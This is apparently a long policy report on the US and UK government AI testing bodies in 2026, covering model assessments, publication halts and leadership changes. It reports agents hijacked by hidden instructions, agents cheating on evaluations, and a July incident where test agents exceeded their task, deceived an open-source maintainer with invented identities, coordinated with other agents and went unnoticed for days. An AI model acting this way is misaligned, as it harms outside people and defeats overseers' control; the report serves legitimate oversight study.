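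Later that month the UK institute and the US centre jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, a week after its release. In one test, the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

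The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They warned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results on censorship, although the Action Plan had called for them. None of the five assessments reports a backdoor. The centre may have looked for backdoors and kept the results private, but it has published less on them than on any other part of Lutnick's remit.

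### Criticism of the comparisons

Several open-model specialists objected to the DeepSeek report. The most hostile, model developer Eric Hartford, called it a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford accused NIST of conflating the use of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running the downloaded model locally, which does not. Hartford also complained that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks, and that NIST had looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

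The point about local use is correct, and it matters to any business that took Lutnick's warning to be about spying. But a model that follows an attacker's instructions is a risk wherever it runs. Hartford was also wrong to suggest that the centre had compared DeepSeek only with closed models, since the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

Lambert and Brand (2025) made a narrower complaint in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, a newsletter about open models. They found that most of the centre's scores were close to DeepSeek's own, but that its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was much too low. They blamed a weak "harness", the software through which a model uses tools. Their download counts for each company's models were also very different from the centre's, because the totals depend on which models and suspicious spikes the analyst leaves out.

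After the V4 Pro report, the same newsletter's *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) traced the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks. The centre's figures support this. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on each of those three, and by at most seven on the other six. One of the three was PortBench, the centre's private benchmark. Another was a set of hacking challenges, where the centre had run only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. The third was the only test of abstract reasoning, and because the centre weighted its five subjects equally, it could count for as much as all the mathematics tests together. A similar index from the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Brand and Lambert disagreed about the true gap, which Lambert believed was larger.

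The centre has not answered these critics by name, but the V4 Pro report deals with some of their points. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than those reported by others, probably because of its instructions, harness and compute limits. It gave every model the same harness and budget to make the comparison fair, and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. For GLM-5.2, it also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%.

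This is a reasonable defence of the ranking but a weaker defence of the number of months. A common harness can still suit one model better than another, and Brand and Lambert wanted each model tested with the tools its developer had trained it to use. But if a developer had tuned its model to the public tests, one would expect a wide gap on the private ones. Nobody outside the centre can tell which explanation accounts for more of the PortBench result, so the eight-month figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

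### Agents, hijacking and cheating

The centre also used its research on AI agents in the assessments. Its DeepSeek tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

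The centre tested GLM-5.2 with a private benchmark called HijackEval, which puts an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers tried 31 publicly available attacks and used the most effective one for each model and task. They then ran an automated system that kept devising new attacks for the particular model. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also seemed to resist the automated system for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. Not all Chinese models therefore shared the weakness that the centre had found in DeepSeek's.

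The centre has also published a research post that NIST lists as *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing the task the tester intended, for example by finding a published solution. The centre treats this as a measurement problem, because a score gained by cheating does not reflect the ability being tested. Cheating resembles reward hacking, one of the subjects of the UK's Alignment Project, so this work is closer to alignment than the centre's remit suggests.

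NIST has also announced an initiative to help the next generation of AI "function securely on behalf of its users" and work with other systems. NIST says the initiative is meant to encourage people to adopt AI with confidence, much as Raimondo argued in 2024 that safety would help innovation.

### Continuity or competition?

Supporters of the Action Plan saw a good deal of continuity in it. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing frontier models for national security risks. Peter Wildeford, an adviser at the think tank IAPS, said in its *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that he was pleased the administration took the security and reliability of AI seriously. Republicans had also supported this kind of work before Trump returned, and in 2024 the House science committee, which they controlled, passed a bill to authorise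 a similar centre.

The testing agreements are stronger evidence because they show what the centre continued to do. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allowed it to test their models before release. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, although the centre had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre ran many of its tests on Inspect, the UK institute's software, and still worked with the British on Kimi K3.

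Tech Policy Press saw a turn towards national competition, though it acknowledged that the earlier institute had also been meant to extend American influence. The centre's choice of what to publish supports this reading. In late 2024 it published detailed results for two American models, Claude and o1. In its five later assessments, it used American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. This may be partly for practical reasons, since the centre can test open-weight models without anyone's consent.

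Some of this work serves both national competition and public safety. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether a simple jailbreak defeats its safeguards, whatever Lutnick's reasons for wanting the test. But the hospital would need the same information about American models, which the new remit gave the centre less reason to publish.

The centre's focus on China also won it allies. In June 2026, after reports that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to continue as far as possible. He argued that the centre's work on DeepSeek helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026).

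## Who has controlled the US centre's work and findings in 2026?

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has been formally responsible for the US centre throughout 2026, but White House officials have gained a say in who runs it and what it publishes. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, because the administration has kept most of its AI testing arrangements private.

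### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he lasted four days. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding and thanked him for his willingness to serve.

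Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The two accounts of Burns's removal are compatible, since the department never explained why it changed its mind. His LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic, so the department presumably knew about it when it chose him, which makes it more likely that the objection came from outside, as the Post reported.

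It was reasonable to object to Burns, because he would have been testing his former employer's models and those of its competitors. But the centre had accepted this kind of conflict before, when it hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so the centre will have fewer good candidates if the White House rules out anyone from a company it is fighting.

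Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In its April statement to reporters, the department had described Fall as the centre's "next Director" without mentioning that the appointment was temporary.

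The official also said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been sworn in on 30 June, so he must have started looking for Fall's successor almost as soon as he arrived. The department expected to name someone "in the coming weeks". In early November Raman was still the centre's acting director, and Fall had joined a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026).

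### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

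The same agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to bring their models to the government before release (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). Trump disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

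Testing models before release had been the centre's job since 2024, but the order put other agencies in the lead. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary among the officials involved in consultation, and Trump's staff added the post later. They also cut the time the government could have with a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners, from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30 in the final order. Some industry officials had pushed for 14.

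Trump's new process also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the test results with developers and researchers, as Budd noted.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It has far more experience of cyberattacks than a standards agency, and it can use secret intelligence about who might carry them out. The centre's remit covers only unclassified evaluations, so in principle the two could divide the work. The order's benchmarking concerns hacking, so it does not cover the centre's biology and chemistry tests.

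CISA was a less obvious choice. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and it had no Senate-confirmed leader. Some officials also thought Trump was giving a new group work that the centre already did.

Lutnick still had some power after the order. Later in June he imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls as effectively a licensing regime, even though Trump had just disclaimed any power to create one. At the time, Fall and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross was also in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the government's response to AI. At least three officials were therefore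 competing for influence over the same subject, and the head of the testing centre was junior to all of them.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal was the first to report, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article and names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within government.

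According to the same account, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt and said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

Later accounts provide less independent confirmation of the halt than they appear to. Budd's letter of 26 June, for example, relies on the Journal for this point. Nobody has published the instruction itself, so its date and exact terms are unknown.

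The centre then published two more assessments:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The centre publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 26 June | Budd asks the White House to let the centre publish |
| 8 July | The centre completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | The centre publishes that assessment |
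| 20 July | Fall resigns |
| 23 July | The centre and the UK institute publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 12 August | NIST updates the Kimi K3 page |

Either the instruction never covered these reports, or someone lifted it or made an exception. The first explanation is plausible because both reports are about Chinese models, which the centre could test without a private agreement with their developer, and the officials were reportedly worried about powerful American models. But both reports also compare the Chinese models with American ones, and CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 findings on both hacking and biology. If the officials meant the instruction to keep such information secret, they did not apply it strictly.

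Budd seems to have thought the halt also covered Chinese models, since he cited the DeepSeek reports as examples of what the public would lose. His request may have helped get the July reports released, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

If officials did stop only reports about American models, the public would barely have noticed, because the centre had not published a detailed assessment of an American model since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

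In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The June instruction can't explain when these test results disappeared, because they were already missing from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May, five weeks before the Journal's story. The centre may have dropped the tests, or kept the results private, for some other reason.

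By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The most recent item in the news section of NIST's page on the centre was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from late that month. But the centre had earlier gone about five months without publishing an assessment, from December 2025 to May 2026, so a four-month gap is by itself weak evidence of a ban. The centre's public assessments of models have stopped, at least for now, but it has continued with its published guidance on measuring uplift.

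In May, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation the section of its website that described its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The deletion made the agreements harder for outsiders to check, but it does not mean that they ended.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). In early August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had reported that many of the details were confidential.

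Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It reached an agreement with the government in September. At the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

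Under the executive order, the framework is voluntary and the government's early access has a time limit. Reuters has reported that the centre plays a role in the framework, so the centre kept some part in testing even though other agencies designed the process. The size of that part is unclear. A company could be working with the NSA on one set of tests and the centre on another, or the centre could be running most of the tests for everyone.

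Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models on published test questions and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help an attacker choose which model to use. But the government could publish its rules without publishing the tests, roughly as the UK institute did in February 2024 when it described its methods and how it chose models. Unless outsiders can see the US rules, they can't tell whether officials treat a company they dislike the same way as its competitors. This is a reasonable concern after Burns's removal and the export controls on Anthropic.

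### From AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had proposed the term at the United Nations because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. More than 50,000 people then voted in a poll on his social media account, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

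Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order covers everything US law already defines as AI, including much simpler systems. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the legal one. Existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old term.

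The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence within two weeks. NIST's current list has the same six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI", and no new task concerning systems more capable than people.

This renaming is therefore even weaker evidence about the research than the one in 2025, when Lutnick announced a new remit along with the new name. The later name followed from a government-wide instruction about words.

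The task list also does not yet reflect the changes in who supervises the centre. It names the White House science office, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among the bodies the centre should coordinate with, but does not give the science office authority over the centre.

### Reporting to the White House

The Information gave the clearest account of how the White House became involved, which Reuters relayed in October. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns was removed and Fall arrived. If the official is right, this would explain how Cairncross could tell a Commerce Department unit in June to stop publishing.

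It would also mean that Lutnick shared control voluntarily. But a White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be brought closer to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Each official had an interest in making their own side look reasonable. The Information cited only the White House official for the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff, whom it did not name.

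In November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The reporter, Garance Burke, relied on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked not to be named because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

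The two stories cite different people and agree on the general direction of the change, so each supports the other on that point. They differ on how formal the change was. The Associated Press did not say which White House office it meant, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

If the staff do report to the cyber office, they have answered to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, since Cairncross left. Trump also named Clayton the administration's AI "czar" in October, to coordinate federal AI policy. An intelligence chief may be more inclined than a standards agency to keep findings secret, although Clayton has not said publicly what he plans for the centre.

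Critics fear that the White House will make technical judgements political. They told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy on AI.

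Nobody has produced an example of the White House altering a finding. The critics' stronger evidence is that a director lost the job because of a former employer, and that officials reportedly stopped the centre from publishing, which would make altering its findings largely unnecessary.

Others argue that a place near the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the centre has a small budget and other agencies had just displaced it from part of its field. But the White House can give it prominence more easily than money, which Congress must approve.

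The UK institute has also moved closer to the head of government, but it has continued to publish frequently, including its directors' advice to Andy Burnham. Being close to a political leader therefore doesn't prevent an institute from publishing, and it matters less than whether the leader wants the findings to be public. Some senior officials in Washington appear not to want that. Burnham announced the UK institute's move openly, so Parliament knows whom to question. The US arrangement is informal, which makes it harder for Congress to know.

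### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties have objected, sometimes to different things. Budd supported the security goals of Trump's order and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He argued that published findings help researchers outside government, and his office presented the letter as a call for the centre to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

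In early August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about how the government assesses frontier models. They asked for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Mark Warner, one of the five, complained of "opaque standards" for judging national security risks and called the government's recent responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models haphazard (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

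In his letter ten days later, Khanna raised the missing censorship results, the centre's lack of a permanent leader and Burns's removal. He said many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

The recipients of these letters show how unclear the lines of authority had become. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick. Khanna wrote to Lutnick. The U.S. Senate (2026) letter went to six people, including the Secretary of State and the White House chief of staff.

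Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called on Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June would write the centre into law, but both chambers would have to pass it first.

A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or move it out of NIST, but it would not necessarily protect its findings. The administration could still choose the director, leave the post vacant or classify them. To prevent another halt like the one in June, Congress would probably have to require the centre to publish its unclassified assessments, or at least to explain to Congress when it withholds one.

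## What reshaped the UK portfolio in 2026?

The UK institute was publishing more about hacking than it ever had, while officials in Washington were limiting what the US centre could publish. Models improved so quickly in early 2026 that the institute's tests were no longer hard enough for them. In July, a few days after Britain changed its prime minister, agents taking one of those tests acted against real people and organisations.

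### Models outgrow the hacking tests

AISI's tests were still hard enough in December 2025. That month, it reported that models had begun to complete expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require at least ten years' experience. In 2023, models had managed only apprentice-level tasks.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, none of which any model could solve a year earlier.

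Those challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. "Cooling Tower" is an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure to finish that range is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

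Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of the same model. The table combines the April results with those in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never (16 of 32 steps on average) | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) | Never |
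| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The later version finished The Last Ones twice as often, although Anthropic had not changed the model's name. A government that tests each model only once, when its developer announces it, could miss an improvement of that size.

To measure the pace of progress, the institute estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of hacking task it would complete 80% of the time. Researchers work out how long each task would take a human expert, then calculate the horizon from how often the model succeeds. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. The researchers then fit an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time.

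In November 2025 the researchers estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the tasks would be almost six times as long after a year, rather than about 2.8 times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend, but the institute could not tell whether a new trend had begun because its tests were no longer hard enough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did this even though the institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that the researchers could not calculate a time horizon.

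The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust for the period before Mythos Preview. It stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any one model was left out, and METR's separate tests of software skills imply 4.2 months. But the institute had timed human experts on only some of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The results led the institute to plan harder tests. The existing ranges had no defenders, so the new ones would have active monitoring and staff responding to the attack. It also wanted to track how AI was being used to find flaws in real systems. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice about how defenders could use the same models.

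On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote to business leaders about the same problem. They warned in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models could do hacking work that had "previously required rare expertise".

The growth of this research shows in the institute's blog. By a rough count, nine of the 39 posts UK AISI listed between 14 February and 26 October 2026 were mainly about hacking or defending against it. Seven of those were about how well models could hack, a subject that had no posts of its own in the year after the renaming. Another eleven posts were about models that misbehave and how to monitor or contain them, so hacking did not displace research on loss of control.

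### An accident in the institute's own tests

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that AI agents taking a hacking test had been acting against people and organisations outside the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

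The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The institute found no evidence that any of this had caused real harm.

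The agents resorted to deception without being told to, while trying to solve the task the testers had set. The testers had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice in such tests. In some runs, the testers had also set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed it had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

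The institute does not know when the agents realised they were affecting the real world, or to what extent they thought they were in a fictional test. An agent that mistook real people for part of an exercise has a different fault from one that knew they were real, and would need different training, though either fault could harm someone.

The institute described this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", but nobody was watching the test itself. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days, until staff found it through general security monitoring. Shepparton News saw the episode as a sign that safeguards around testing agents are lax. The government did not make the institute's staff available for interview, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

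The institute had earlier warnings. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, despite measures to prevent this. A week before the alert, it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. The institute later admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

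The institute then changed how it tests:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.
- New monitoring will watch tests as they run and be able to block actions outside their scope.
- Staff will make extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.
- The institute is going back through old tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and planned an outside review by METR.

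These controls could make the tests less realistic. A human attacker would have the internet, so an agent without it may look less dangerous than it is. The institute hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which parts of the network an agent can reach.

The incident also brought hacking research and alignment research closer together. The hacking tests had mainly measured what a model could do when told to attack something. The institute now also wanted to know when a model would do so without being told to. Its autumn studies of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 were direct follow-ups, but this line of research began before the incident, and seven of the eleven blog posts about misbehaviour and containment came out before 28 July.

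### A new prime minister and new directors

Andy Burnham took office as prime minister in the week of 20 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), replacing Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician. The institute had already published its spring hacking tests and its main studies of sabotage, so its portfolio was changing before he took office.

The institute's leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont was still its director in December 2025. Henry de Zoete was a director by 7 September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him in that role, and Nate Burnikell was his fellow director by November.

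In May, Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up her full-time roles because of personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office did not explain what the AI Taskforce does, but it is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became the institute.

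The announcement contains no sign that Burnham wanted different research. The change may still affect the institute, because its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also left in 2026. Within a year, the institute lost the full-time work of its two most senior technical leaders, just as ministers were asking it for more advice.

### Best practice for developers

On 12 October the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It described the paper as its view of the challenges facing companies that build frontier models, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute would work with industry and others to develop those practices.

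The institute had been moving in this direction since at least 2024, when it organised a conference to help AI companies write safety frameworks. In February 2025 it proposed principles for testing safeguards against misuse. In July 2026 the international network of institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, according to AISI. That guidance was mainly for people who test AI. The October paper is about how companies should develop AI, which is closer to what a regulator would cover.

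This is a limited move towards setting norms. The institute can recommend a practice but cannot require a company to follow it, and it said it would develop the practices with industry. That should make them more workable, but companies may resist practices that would slow them down.

The institute continued its research while writing guidance. Two weeks after the paper, it published two studies of AI models used in biology, an area where it had mostly kept its work private. One found that removing dangerous material from an open-weight protein model's training data made the model safer, but that further training could undo this. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from a published description. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection. Both studies could help the institute decide which practices to recommend.

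The greater pressure to work on standards came from Burnham. The institute had already planned to help write international standards at its own pace, but now it had to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami.

### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and published the letter the same afternoon. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him about AI, published a transcript.

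The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI would build more capable AI without human involvement.

They also doubted current safety methods, seeing "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This lack of evidence does not mean that the methods will fail. The institute's alignment team had expressed a similar view since 2025.

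They concluded that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, perhaps with serious consequences, but they were again "highly uncertain".

Burnham put the danger more strongly, telling MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". His office also quoted him calling the situation "a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed the first remark to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript it is Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read. Anyone who relied on the news coverage could have thought the institute was more certain than it was.

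The directors' evidence included the institute's own measurements. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter gave the doubling time for hacking tasks as eight months, then under five by February, with faster progress since. These figures are good evidence that models are improving quickly, but only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because people could have produced the same improvement with more computing power or better ideas. The institute has some more direct evidence from its software engineering tests, in which models succeeded at more than 40% of hour-long tasks by late 2025, up from under 5% two years earlier. Companies may also have given it information in confidence.

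### Burnham's four principles

Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement:

1. People must stay in control of AI, which means being able to tell when it is going wrong and to intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
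4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham wanted the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, but accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

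Burnham cited hacking as a major reason for the urgency. The previous week, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The principles mostly suit research the institute was already doing. Its alignment and control teams work on the problem in the first principle, and its testers could carry out the checks in the third, so Burnham is unlikely to redirect the portfolio much. He may instead change how the institute divides its time, since advising other governments and drafting standards will occupy many of the experts who run its studies.

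The Prime Minister's agenda and the institute's research seem to have influenced each other. Burnham told MPs that his statement came partly from the institute and partly from recent conversations with company leaders, some of whom had asked for intervention.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

In September 2026 the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill became a political issue. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

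The most direct argument for legal powers is that the institute can do nothing if a company refuses access for a bad reason. Developers may be least willing to share the models it most needs to see. Anthropic may have had a good reason to refuse, or may only have wanted a delay, and the institute said it was still working closely with the company to investigate the July incident.

Others argued that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Ritchie wrote in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour had based its 2024 promise of binding rules on abilities that models might have in future, and that Mythos now had them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in a letter published by the UK Parliament whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

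The case for voluntary cooperation is that it gives the institute access that would be hard to write into a law. Companies have switched off their filters for its tests, given it more than one version of an unreleased model, and let it attack the monitoring systems they use internally. A company under a legal duty might provide only what the law required. Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose the newest models is another argument against a law. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

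The institute's publications in 2026 are evidence against another possible criticism, that it will avoid embarrassing the companies because it depends on their goodwill. Its incident report named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also published an unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra. In its first technical results, in 2024, it had identified models only by colour. It may still have kept other findings private.

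The two approaches are compatible. Parliament could require companies to report serious incidents and to give the institute basic access before releasing a powerful model in Britain, and companies could still offer more. A company could still release its models elsewhere first, which is Reynolds's concern, but a narrow duty would give it less reason to do so than a full licensing system would. The duty also seems necessary for Burnham's third principle, since independent experts cannot check a company that refuses them access.

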